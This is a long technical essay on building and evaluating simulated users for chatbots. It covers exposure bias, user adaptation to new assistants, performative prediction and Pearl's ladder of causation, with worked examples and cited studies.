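Turn-by-turn notes avoid the bias because they use only what has already happened, so even mistaken notes cannot reveal what happens later. Replacing 30% of the notes in the training data with random ones raised the variance ratio at five turns only from 1.02 to 1.26. However, these notes give less control over the simulated user, because its mood now depends on how the conversation goes.

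Developers can regain some control by setting a starting mood and a rule for how it changes. Tennenholtz and colleagues compared this with the label "ends frustrated" on the four unfamiliar assistants. With the label, 75% to 78% of simulated users became frustrated, whichever assistant they talked to. With a "low patience" rule, 38.6% became frustrated with the expert and 9.8% with an assistant designed to be empathetic. The rule is much more useful for comparing assistants, although there was no group of impatient real shoppers to check these figures against. With a rule for average patience, simulated frustration rates were one to five percentage points above the human rates.

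The third remedy keeps the label but gives the simulator the new assistant's instructions, so it can learn what the label means for each assistant. This requires access to the instructions, or at least a written summary of how the assistant behaves. It also relies on the simulator generalising from the few assistants in its training data. The label still contains information about the future, and the variance ratio in the shopping test still grew with conversation length.

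Combining turn-by-turn notes with the assistant's instructions worked best. In theory, the notes alone should have been enough, since a simulated user who reacts correctly to each message doesn't need to know the assistant's instructions. The improvement from adding the instructions suggests that some of the remaining error came from unfamiliar histories rather than from look-ahead bias.

### When users adapt

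So far, we have assumed that users follow the same rule with both assistants. But people learn what an assistant can do, and they bring that experience to their next conversation. If H covers only the current conversation, that experience is part of U. A new assistant can then change P(U | H), the mix of users with a given history, which can change the replies that follow a given message.

The best experimental evidence that people adjust to a new model comes from image generation. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to recreate a target picture in at least ten attempts, and randomly assigned them to DALL-E 2 or one of two versions of DALL-E 3. DALL-E 3 normally has GPT-4 rewrite each prompt first, but in one version the researchers instructed GPT-4 to leave prompts unchanged. People using that version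 produced images closer to the target than people using DALL-E 2 did, and wrote prompts that were 24% longer.

The researchers then fed the prompts written for DALL-E 2 into DALL-E 3. This gave only 51% of the improvement, and the rest came from people writing different prompts. A developer who tests a new model by replaying old user messages could therefore miss about half of its benefit. Replaying the prompts written for DALL-E 3 on DALL-E 2 brought no significant gain, so the change in prompts helped only with DALL-E 3.

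This does not prove that people's underlying rule had changed. They could see their earlier images, so a predictor given the whole session might predict the longer prompts as ordinary reactions to better pictures. Relative to the history available to the predictor, the rule changes when people carry what they have learned into a new session whose log doesn't include the old one.

Chat logs suggest that users change how they phrase requests when the assistant changes. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied how people phrased their opening requests in about 140,000 WildChat sessions. Most users settled into fixed habits within three to five sessions. But 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 began to vary their phrasing again, about as much as new users did. These people chose when to switch, and may have switched because they had new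 kinds of tasks.

Other evidence suggests that individual users change little. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months in 2024. The complexity of a typical user's messages rose by only 6% to 10%. Changes across the whole user population were about three times as large, mainly because people who joined later behaved differently from the start. So when a predictor becomes less accurate after a launch, the cause may be new users rather than changes in existing ones. But the study measured broad features such as sentence length and type of task, and these could stay much the same even if people reacted differently to particular messages. Hicke and Tomlinson also found that WildChat has an unusually large share of heavy users, which makes it a doubtful guide to how most people would react to a new assistant.

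People can also change while the assistant stays the same. *PAIR* (2026) describes a two-week trial of a conversational agent that responds to people's emotions. The number of characters per message fell by about 4% a day, even though people rated the agent as more helpful over time. One participant had learned to use as few words as possible, but another shared less because the advice had become repetitive. A predictor trained on the first few days would predict longer messages than people were writing by the end. A reader of the logs could not tell from the shorter messages alone whether someone was satisfied or losing interest.

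Over several years, users' adaptation to an assistant is hard to separate from everything else that changes. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) analyses 138,000 conversations, dating back to December 2022, that 300 people donated. These people gradually used ChatGPT for a wider range of topics and disclosed more kinds of personal information. During the same period, OpenAI replaced the underlying model several times, and ChatGPT began to talk about itself in human terms about twice as often.

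### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a general theory of models that change the data they are supposed to predict. In one of its examples, a bank predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper uses D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when a model with parameters θ is in use. In causal terms, this is the distribution after a "do" intervention that sets the model to θ. For a chatbot, θ would be the assistant, and D(θ) the conversations people have with it.

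The usual response to such changes is to retrain the model on new data, deploy it and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process converges if the data change only slightly when the model does and the loss function meets certain conditions, including strong convexity. Neural networks generally do not satisfy that condition. The proof also assumes that a model produces the same data every time it is deployed. This assumption did not hold in the *PAIR* trial, where participants' messages kept getting shorter with the same agent.

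Even if retraining converges, the predictor is accurate for people using the current assistant and may be no better at predicting what they would do with a different one. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) points out that a model can lower its prediction error either by learning more about people or by steering them towards more predictable behaviour. If a new assistant ended every message with a menu and asked users to reply "1" or "2", perplexity on the new logs would fall sharply, but the predictor would be no better at predicting what those users would write without the menu.

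## What is exposure bias, and how does it affect models of users?

A user simulator can make errors even if the assistant and its users stay the same. Researchers use the term "exposure bias" for two separate causes of such errors. In text generation, it means that a model learns to continue real text but later has to continue text it generated itself. In recommender systems, which choose the films or products people see, it means that the data contain people's reactions only to what the system showed them. A simulator trained on conversation logs can have both problems, and testing it on held-out conversations from the same logs can fail to reveal either.

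### A simulated tenant after three turns

In training, a next-message predictor gets the recorded conversation so far at every turn. Even if it would have opened the conversation differently from the real user, it gets the real opening before it predicts the user's second message. In a simulation, the history consists of the predictor's own messages and the assistant's answers to them.

Suppose a simulator plays a tenant who wants a deposit back. Most real tenants open with a line or two, but the simulator writes a polite paragraph with the dates of the tenancy, the sum and the number of the relevant clause. With all these details, the assistant skips its usual questions and sends a finished letter. In the logs, people who got a letter that early mostly knew some tenancy law, so the simulator's second message is a question about limitation periods, and the assistant answers in legal terms.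 By the third turn, the conversation resembles almost nothing in the logs, and the simulator may copy the assistant's style or even write the assistant's part. The simulator's second message may have been a good prediction given the conversation so far, but the developer is now testing the assistant on a user who sounds legally trained instead of the typical tenant they wanted.

Simulators do make opening mistakes of this kind. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for AI agents. UserLM-8b's messages contained an average of 4.8 identifiers, such as order numbers, compared with 2.6 in people's messages. It sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer service agent. Exposure bias doesn't explain a bad first message, because the simulator hasn't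 written anything yet, but every later message has to build on that first one.

### How fast errors can grow

Suppose a simulator writes an out-of-character message 2% of the time when it continues a real history. If mistakes have no lasting effect, a 20-turn conversation has 0.4 bad turns on average. If one mistake makes every later turn bad too, the chance that turn t is bad is 1 − 0.98^t, and the average number of bad turns grows much faster as the conversation gets longer.

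| Turns (T) | Bad turns if mistakes have no lasting effect | Bad turns if one mistake ruins the rest | Upper bound, T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 1.04 | 2 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 3.71 | 8 |

A held-out test would show 2% at every turn, because it always supplies the real history.

The last column comes from *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010). In imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert, such as a driver, from recordings. Here the expert is the real user and the copy is the simulator. Let ε be the average chance of a mistake per turn on recorded histories. Over T turns, the chance of any mistake is at most Tε, and a mistake can ruin at most T turns, so the expected number of ruined turns is at most Tε × T = T²ε. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to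 No-Regret Online Learning* that some problems do produce this quadratic growth.

The bound assumes that the loss on a single turn is at most 1, and that the assistant is the same one as in the logs. It also assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, as *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) points out. Users don't, since two people with the same history may write different things. The argument still works if ε is the total variation distance between the simulator's probabilities and the real ones, averaged over recorded histories.

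Error grows more slowly if the conversation can recover from a mistake. Ross and colleagues show that if each mistake adds at most u to the total error, all the mistakes together add at most uTε, with ε now measured in the situations that the copy's own actions lead to. An overly detailed opening might do little harm if the conversation is back to normal two turns later. In their training method, DAgger, the copy acts, the expert says what to do in the situations it reached, and these answers are added to the training data. For a user simulator, this would mean paying people to take over conversations that the simulator had begun, as if they had written its earlier messages themselves.

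More recent theory gives more favorable results for training with log loss, which is how language models learn. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the model uses the same parameters at every step, the number of recordings needed to keep the total error below a fixed level grows in proportion to T, not T². For experts who vary, as users do, it also proves that quadratic growth can still be unavoidable unless mistakes are recoverable in a similar sense.

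### Practising on its own output

*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) introduced an early remedy, which gives the model some of its own output during training. At each word, the model randomly receives either the real previous word or one it generated, and the share of generated words rises as training goes on. On image captions, the method raised a measure of overlap with human captions from 28.8 to 30.6, and it helped the team win a captioning competition. Using only generated words from the start reduced the score to 11.2. Mixing in random words instead of the model's own gave 29.2, so part of the gain may have come from training on noisier input.

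However, the model must still predict the recorded next word, even when its own words have made that word wrong. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) gives the example of a recorded sentence, "I took a long walk". If the model has already written "I took a walk", training pushes it to write "walk" again. According to *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021), Huszár suspected in 2015 that the method was inconsistent, meaning that even unlimited data would not necessarily lead the model to the right probabilities.

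Doing this with whole messages would be worse. If the simulated tenant has already asked for something faster, training on the recorded reply "Is there anything faster?" would teach the model to ask twice. The recorded assistant message would also answer what the real tenant wrote, not what the simulated one wrote.

### Do models recover from their mistakes?

Researchers disagree about how much errors build up in generated text. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had a language model continue either real text or text of its own. Human raters scored the quality of the continuation 3.61 out of 5 after 60 words of real text and 3.59 after 60 words of the model's own text. For consistency with the earlier text, the scores were 3.93 and 3.80. These gaps, of about 1% and 3%, were no wider after 60 words than after 20. When the researchers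 shuffled the words of the earlier text, the continuation was worse at first but improved as the model kept writing. He and colleagues call this self-recovery and suggest that the problem of exposure bias may be overestimated.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, came to the opposite conclusion. They had a small GPT-2 model write passages of up to 512 tokens and found that its accumulated error grew almost with the square of the length. The model made 39% more error than it would have without accumulation when it chose words at random according to its probabilities, and 61% more when it always chose the most likely word. Perplexity does not include this extra error because it is calculated with real text as the history at every step.

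Raters in one study judged whether a passage read well, while Arora and colleagues measured how far the model's probabilities were from those of a reference model. A passage can read well even when those probabilities are far apart. For simulated users, the second measure is closer to what a developer needs. If a simulated tenant starts writing like a lawyer, its later messages may be well written but still unlike a tenant's.

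Both studies used single passages from very old models, so they provide little evidence about the size of the problem in conversations today. In a conversation, the assistant's replies can also reduce the problem or make it worse. If a simulated user writes an odd message, a clarifying question may lead it back to realistic behavior, but a reply that takes the message at face value will make it drift further.

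A developer can adapt He and colleagues' test to check whether a simulator's own earlier messages make its later ones less lifelike. The simulator takes over some real conversations at the fifth turn and writes the user's messages in others from the beginning. If its fifth messages are much less lifelike in the conversations it began, its own earlier messages are probably the cause.

### Replies to messages nobody sent

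A film service has ratings for films that people watched, usually because the service recommended them, and few or none for films it never showed. Conversation logs similarly lack users' replies to messages the assistant never sent. This gap is called a lack of overlap. It would exist even if the assistant chose at random among its usual messages, so it is a different problem from confounding.

Suppose the assistant in the logs answered deposit complaints with a draft letter 80% of the time and a question about the lease 20% of the time. It never suggested mediation. The developer is considering having it suggest mediation, and uses two predictors to estimate how many users would give up after each of the three messages.

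| | Letter | Lease question | Mediation | Loss on held-out logs (nats) | Loss if the assistant sent mediation (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users who would give up | 30% | 20% | 45% | – | – |
| Predictor 1 | 30% | 20% | 15% | 0.589 | 0.943 |
| Predictor 2 | 30% | 20% | 45% | 0.589 | 0.688 |

The held-out scores are identical because every test conversation contains either the letter or the lease question. A test set that was a thousand times as large, or made up of new users or later dates, would also produce a tie. But a developer who picked Predictor 1 would switch to mediation, expecting fewer people to give up, when mediation is the worst of the three messages.

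A more useful test is to hold out one kind of message, for example by removing every conversation with a lease question from the training data and then testing the predictor on those conversations. Meshi and colleagues did something similar when they trained simulators on conversations with a good shop assistant and tested them on conversations with a bad one. Such tests show how accurately a predictor handles unfamiliar messages in general, but they can only use messages that some assistant has sent.

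If the assistant uses the predictor to choose its messages, some prediction errors can last indefinitely. For example, if the predictor wrongly predicts that mediation will drive people away, the assistant never suggests it, so no log ever contains the evidence that would correct the prediction. If the predictor instead greatly underestimates how many people give up after mediation, the assistant will suggest it often, and the mistake will appear in the next log.

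### Asking a simulated user for the missing replies

Zeng and colleagues use a simulated user to supply the missing replies to drafts their assistant discarded. The assistant, a Qwen3-8B model, learns to predict the replies to all its drafts. They also train it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for doing the task well with little effort from the user.

| Training | Mathematics (problems solved) | Coding (tests passed) | Writing (overlap with reference text) |
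|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 74.1% | 48.9% | 17.9% |
| With drafting and revising, but no training on replies | 77.8% | 47.0% | 18.0% |
| With drafting, revising and training on replies | 79.6% | 51.1% | 19.1% |

In mathematics, about two-thirds of the improvement came from drafting and revising, without any training on replies. In coding and writing, almost all of it depended on that training. Each difference between the last two rows is small enough to be due to chance, but training on replies raised the score in all six comparisons that Zeng and colleagues made, including three without the penalty for user effort. It also reduced the number of replies users had to write by 8% in coding and 17% in writing, and on coding tasks it raised the word overlap between predicted and actual replies from 12.8% to 43.8%.

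Using a simulated user in this way assumes that it reacts to a bad draft as a real user would. In these experiments, its reactions match the user's by design, because the same Qwen3-32B model also plays the user in the conversations and in the final test. The results therefore show that simulated replies to unseen drafts are useful when they are accurate. Zeng and colleagues consider a study with people the most important next step.

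When the simulated user replies to a discarded draft, its prompt also includes the assistant's earlier drafts from that round and the predicted replies to them. A real user would see only that draft, and might complain about something that a reader of the previous version would consider an improvement.

In a real product, users' replies could correct only some of the simulator's mistakes. The assistant normally shows a draft when the simulator predicts that the user will be satisfied, so a real complaint would show that the prediction was too optimistic. If the assistant discards a draft that users would have liked, they never see it, so their replies can't correct that mistake.

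### Simulated and real shoppers in four countries

Comparisons with people show how much simulated users can differ from real ones, but exposure bias doesn't cause every difference. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play customers in 18 retail tasks from τ-bench. GPT-4o played the shop's agent throughout, and it also played the customer in the simulations. The researchers chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, based on how many of five simulated attempts had succeeded.

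| | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|
| User messages with polite wording | 39.2% | 19.9% |
| User messages with a question | 18.8% | 9.8% |
| Success on the hardest tasks (US participants) | 0% | 30.8% |
| Success on moderately easy tasks (US participants) | 60% | 39.0% |
| Failures caused by the agent alone | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Failures caused by the user alone | 40.0% | 62.2% |

Exposure bias could explain some of the politeness. Once a simulated customer has been polite, its earlier messages make further politeness more likely. The model may also have been trained on few examples of customers reacting to an agent's mistakes. But if simulated users are already too polite in their first message, continuing from their own output cannot be the main cause. The published averages combine all turns, so they don't show whether this is the case. Seshadri and colleagues found that telling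 simulated users to be less polite brought their success rates closer to those of the groups they had matched worst. This suggests a general tendency toward a polite tone, perhaps from GPT-4o's training as a helpful assistant.

Part of the gap on the hardest tasks is probably due to chance. An agent that succeeds at a task one time in five will fail five times in a row about 33% of the time, so some tasks with no simulated successes would have had one on a sixth attempt. But chance doesn't explain the gap on the moderately easy tasks well. The agent succeeded with simulated users on 67.8% of all retail tasks, so repeating tasks that had scored 60% should, if anything, have raised their success rate.

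Exposure bias does not explain why people caused more of the failures. A simulated user has its instructions in the prompt at every turn, while a person can misread or forget them. Some of these failures may come from the role play, since real customers usually know what they want to return.

A fault in the simulator also cannot explain why the agent served some people worse than others, because no simulator took part in its conversations with them. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of American participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 18 to 34, the rates were 46.2% in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant. The researchers compared every group with the same simulated results, which cannot match all the groups if their real success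 rates differ. If GPT-4o learned from too little text by speakers of some dialects, the data is short of people rather than messages.

The agent's success rate also depended on which model played the customer. On the full set of retail tasks, it was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. The models may recover differently from their own mistakes, but they may also differ in other ways, and the newer model's training data may have included the tasks.

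UserLM-8b is more likely than GPT-4o to show exposure bias, because it learned from ChatGPT logs, which probably contain few conversations with an airline's booking agent. Zhou and colleagues scored similarity to real users on a 100-point index. UserLM-8b scored 62.0, the best simulator scored 76.0, and one group of people compared with another scored 92.7. The agent succeeded more often with most general-purpose models than with people, but less often with UserLM-8b. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower success to UserLM's difficulty following complicated instructions. Neither they nor Seshadri and colleagues had simulators take over real conversations partway through, so we don't know how much of the gap between simulators and people comes from simulators continuing their own messages.

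## Where do user-facing models stand on Pearl's ladder of causation?

With confounded logs, drifting simulated users and messages that no log contains, a developer has the same problem of needing to answer one kind of question with data suited to another. Pearl's ladder of causation sorts questions into three kinds: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Mathematicians have worked out how far data of one kind can be used to answer questions of another, and their results apply to any model of users, regardless of size.

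### Three questions about one reply

Suppose the person with the deposit complaint got the draft letter and replied, "Is there anything faster?" Each rung of the ladder corresponds to a different question about that reply.

| Rung | Question | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How often do users who got the letter after this history ask for something faster? | P(R \| H, A) |
| Intervention | How often would users with this history ask for something faster if the assistant sent all of them the letter? | P(R \| H, do(A)) |
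| Counterfactual | Would this user, who got the letter and asked for something faster, also have asked after the question about the lease? | P(R(a′) = r \| H, A = a, R = r) |

In the last row, a is the letter, a′ is the question about the lease, and R(a′) is the reply this user would have given to that question.

Questions about association can be answered from records alone. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl gives the example that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, a pattern that can be found in sales data. Asking what would happen if the shop doubled its price is an interventional question, which can't be answered from sales data alone. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) points out that interventional questions usually look forward, while counterfactual questions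 look back at something that has already happened. For example, a team choosing next month's default message has an interventional question, while a team investigating whether a message drove one particular customer away has a counterfactual one.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses an invented example to show how much answers from different rungs of the ladder can differ. A drug helps patients with a natural resistance to a disease and harms everyone else. Nobody can observe resistance, but only resistant patients have high blood pressure, and doctors give the drug mostly to patients with high blood pressure.

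| Question about the drug | Answer |
|---|---|
| Association: how many patients survive? | 74% of those who took it and 32% of those who didn't |
| Intervention: how many would survive if all patients took it, or if none did? | 25% if all did and 40% if none did |
| Counterfactual: of the untreated patients who survived, how many would have survived with the drug? | 11% |

The drug looks excellent in the records, but giving it to everyone would be disastrous. The counterfactual answer shows that the doctors were right to withhold it from most of the patients who survived without it. A chatbot's message could likewise work well for the people who get it now but badly as a default.

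Bareinboim and colleagues could calculate all three answers because they had written out the hidden facts about patients, how common each one is, and the rule that produces each outcome. Researchers call this full description of the mechanism a structural causal model, and nobody has one for chatbot users.

### What the causal hierarchy theorem rules out

The causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues prove, applies when we have data but don't know the mechanism that produced them. Even unlimited data from one rung almost always leave some questions on a higher rung unanswered, because a different mechanism would produce the same data but give a different answer. For example, the two services had identical logs, but comforting users raised continuation in one and lowered it in the other. More data from the same rung or more computing power can't distinguish between such mechanisms.

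"Almost always" here means that a mechanism picked at random, from any smooth distribution over mechanisms, has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions at all between association and intervention, but there are a few between intervention and counterfactuals. One is a user who always pastes back exactly the code that the assistant sent. Nothing hidden affects that user's reply, so an experiment on such users would also show what any of them would have sent after different code.

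Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result. It rules out causal conclusions from data alone, but not from data combined with assumptions. For example, if a developer can assume that the assistant responded only to the recorded history, then conditioning on a message that the log covers gives the same prediction as intervening to send it. That assumption has to come from knowledge of how the assistant runs.

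In a conversation, we can also assume that a reply can't influence the message before it. Some of the pairs of mechanisms in the paper differ only in whether X affects Y or Y affects X, and timing rules out many of these alternatives. It does not rule out a hidden fact that influences both messages.

The theorem is also about exact answers. It guarantees that lower-rung data leave some higher-rung question without an exact answer, but it doesn't make all such questions equally hard, and data can still narrow the range of possible answers. For example, the comfort log limited the effect to between −60 and +40 points.

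### Why experiments do not settle counterfactuals

Suppose a company runs a large, well-run experiment that randomly sends each user one of two messages, and exactly half of the recipients of each message reply "yes". The average effect of switching messages is therefore zero. Suppose also that every user carries a hidden coin that landed heads or tails before the message arrived. Either of two mechanisms would then produce the company's result.

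| Hidden coin | Message never matters: reply to message 1 | Message never matters: reply to message 2 | Message reverses the reply: reply to message 1 | Message reverses the reply: reply to message 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tails | No | No | No | Yes |

Suppose a user got message 1 and said "yes", which means the coin landed heads. This user would certainly have said "yes" to message 2 as well if the message never matters, and "no" if the message reverses the reply. The two mechanisms therefore imply opposite answers about what each user would have said to the other message, even though they imply the same results for every experiment on these two messages. Bareinboim and colleagues give a version in which a patient takes a treatment and dies. Without the treatment, the patient would still have died under one mechanism but would have survived under the other.

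A mix of both kinds of user would also fit the result. If 30% of users would change their answer depending on the message and the rest would give the same answer to both, half of each group would still say "yes" to each message. Repeating the experiment with a billion users would not reveal the 30%.

The difference can matter for product decisions as well as for assigning blame. Choosing between the two messages never changes an indifferent user's answer, but an assistant that could find out how the coin had landed could get a "yes" from every reversing user. If the coin stands for something recordable, such as whether the user is in a hurry, an experiment that records it will show that one message always gets a "yes" from hurried users and the other always gets a "yes" from the rest. Recording more about users therefore lets experiments answer more questions, although users who match on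 everything recorded may still differ.

When the two messages get different results, an experiment limits the possible counterfactual answers. Suppose 55% of users say "yes" to message 1 and 45% to message 2. Then at least 10% of users, and at most 55%, would say "yes" to message 1 and "no" to message 2. So if someone got message 1 and said "yes", the chance that they would have said "no" to message 2 is between 10/55, or about 18%, and 100%. If the company could also assume that everyone who would say "yes" to message 2 would say "yes" to message 1, the chance would be exactly 10/55. This fits the rule in the short note *3 layer causal hierarchy* that randomised trials can estimate interventional probabilities, but counterfactual ones need a structural model or at least some of its properties.

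### Four systems and the questions people ask of them

A user-facing model's place on the ladder depends more on how its training data arose than on its training method. Bareinboim and colleagues' table of the ladder offers a useful first guess based on method. It lists supervised and unsupervised learning, in which a model learns from fixed data, beside association, and reinforcement learning beside intervention. But a next-message predictor trained on logs from an assistant that chose its messages at random has experimental data, even though its training is supervised. Reinforcement learning on old transcripts of human support agents uses observational data. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly sorts methods by how the system interacts with its surroundings while it learns. In online learning, for instance, the system tries out policies in the real environment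 and observes what follows.

| System | Training data | A question the data can answer | A question that goes beyond the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-message predictor fitted to logs | Replies to messages that the logging policy chose | Which replies usually follow this message? | Which of two drafts would get the better reply? |
| Assistant trained on reactions to its own sampled messages | A reward for each message it sent | Which of the messages it tried works better after this history? | What would happen after a message it never tried? |
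| System tuned by randomised tests | Results for versions that a company assigned at random | Which version works better on average? | Would this user have stayed with the other version? |
| Simulator replaying a recorded conversation with one message changed | Often the same logs as the predictor's | What do users with this history tend to write? | What would this particular user have written? |

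Replaying a recorded conversation with a changed message is the most demanding of these uses, although it may look like an ordinary simulation. A correct replay requires the simulator to infer from the user's real reply the hidden facts that probably led to it, change the message while keeping those facts fixed, and then produce a new reply. If the simulator just writes a fresh reply to the new message, it ignores the evidence in the real one. The result then describes people with this history in general, which is an interventional answer at best.

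A developer can improve on this by including the user's real reply in the simulator's prompt. Someone who asked for something faster after the letter would probably still be in a hurry after the question about the lease. But for the users with hidden coins, no log or experiment shows whether a "yes" should stay a "yes", so the simulator's answer would depend entirely on assumptions from elsewhere.

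### What live rewards teach an assistant

An assistant that learns from users' reactions to its own messages has better evidence about effects than a predictor fitted to somebody else's logs. Its choice of message depends only on its input and chance, so differences in reaction to different messages among users with the same input are effects of the messages. The assistant may still not learn a model of its effects on users.

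Suppose an assistant answers deposit complaints with the draft letter 80% of the time and the question about the lease 20% of the time. Users approve of the letter in 60% of cases and of the question in 50%. In policy-gradient training, a common form of reinforcement learning, each message has a score that determines how likely the assistant is to send it. If every message has its own score, training changes that score on average in proportion to

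π(A | H) × (average reward after A − average reward over all messages)

The average reward over all messages is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.58. The letter's score therefore changes by 0.8 × 0.02 = +0.016 and the question's by 0.2 × (−0.08) = −0.016, so the assistant becomes more likely to send the letter. The changes would be the same if approval had been 30% for the letter and 20% for the question. They depend on which message did better and by how much, and they don't record how many users approved or what anyone wrote back. This assistant never suggests mediation, so π(A | H) = 0 for that message and its score doesn't change.

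A large model might still learn more about users, but this kind of reward doesn't require it. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent maximising only its immediate reward can behave optimally without learning how its actions change its environment. An assistant trained on ratings of single messages is close to that case. It could become very good at writing messages that people approve of without learning anything about whether those people got their deposits back. The paper also suggests there may be a version of Pearl's hierarchy for agents, in which different abilities require different amounts of causal knowledge.

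### Are language models causal parrots?

The data discussed so far have been conversations and rewards, but most user-facing models start out as language models trained on a large part of the internet, including textbooks on persuasion and reports of experiments. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives them causal knowledge.

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) describe a "loop hole" in the hierarchy theorem's apparent implication that training on ever more text can't lead to causal conclusions. The text itself can state causal facts. Someone who has only a table of altitudes and temperatures needs further assumptions to work out which affects which, but Wikipedia states that temperature falls with altitude. For a language model, that sentence is just another observation, yet it contains the answer to an interventional question. They conjecture that language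 models give correct causal answers only when the relevant fact was in the training text and repeating it helped to lower the training loss. On this view, the models learn associations between sentences about causes without learning about the causes themselves.

One paper tested several models on 20 questions, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 got 45% right, Luminous got 50%, and Meta's OPT got 20%. Always answering "yes" would have scored 75%. GPT-4 got all of them right, but an earlier version of the paper was online before GPT-4 was trained, so the model may have seen the questions.

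Results on another 15 questions fit the conjecture less well. Some of the questions used made-up things such as "quabs" and "blaongs", and GPT-4 answered all 15 correctly when the prompt included worked examples. GPT-4 can't have read that quabs cause blaongs. It may have learned the form of the argument from text, but applying it to new cases is more than repeating facts. Zečević and colleagues accept that they can't prove the conjecture, since they would have to find the facts in the training data behind each answer.

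For predicting a message's effect, it doesn't matter where a correct answer comes from. Zečević and colleagues likewise define a model as causal with respect to a question if it gives the right interventional answer, whatever the source. They also warn that text contains false causal claims. If writers of customer-service blogs agree that apologies calm people down, a model trained on their posts will probably predict that apologies work, whether or not they do in a particular product.

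### Learning to experiment by reading

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) respond to Pearl's remark that any system trained only on observed data stays on the lowest rung. They argue that learning passively is different from learning from observational data. Experimental results in a scientific paper are still experimental when someone else reads them, and the internet contains many reports from people who changed something, described what happened and explained why.

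They also showed that a model can learn by imitation how to experiment. In their main test, five variables influenced one another in a pattern that changed every round. An expert first altered each variable in turn to see what it did, then used the results to raise a chosen variable as far as possible. The model learned only by copying recordings of this expert, in which D never affected E. They then gave it new systems where D was the main influence on E. The model ran its own experiments, found the link and came close to the best possible result. Its choices matched the optimal ones more often than they matched those of simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had worked best so far.

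A language model with 70 billion parameters did something similar in a text game about objects of different colours, shapes and textures. It got four worked examples in which two of these features determined the reward, and then had to discover that the third did. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

These results count against the idea that passive training can never lead beyond association. But the models succeeded because they could intervene during the test, and Lampinen and colleagues say that confounding remains a problem for passive learners. An assistant can intervene, for example by asking a user a question and adapting to the answer, but a next-message predictor can't, so it can't use a learned strategy for experimenting. The tested systems were also far simpler than a person, and a person remembers the first message when the second one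 arrives.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, argue instead from what a system can do. They prove that if an agent keeps making good decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment, without retraining, its decisions are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of that environment. The approximation becomes exact as the decisions become optimal. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had an unfamiliar treatment. To keep making good decisions there, the doctor must know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

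Their proof covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, such as classifying an image, so it doesn't cover an assistant whose messages affect the user. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change their environment.

Richens and Everitt's result is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem. The theorem limits what anyone can infer from observations, while Richens and Everitt show what must be true of an agent that already copes with nearly every change. They add that an agent can't learn a causal model, and so can't become this robust, if its training data don't determine one. Their result therefore gives no support to a predictor that has only done well on held-out conversations from the same logs, because that test involves no changes.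 It does suggest that testing a predictor with many different assistants and kinds of users could increase confidence in it.

### Forecasts of real experiments

The dispute is easier to judge when language models' forecasts of experiments can be compared with the actual results. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, covers 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate people's responses to each treatment. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85 and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions. According to Steve Bickley, an economist at QUT in Australia, the study has since appeared in *Nature*.

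A high correlation doesn't show that the predicted effects were the right size, because it would be the same if every prediction were three times too large. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, reran 156 psychology and management experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 as participants. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. The effects they produced were consistently too large.

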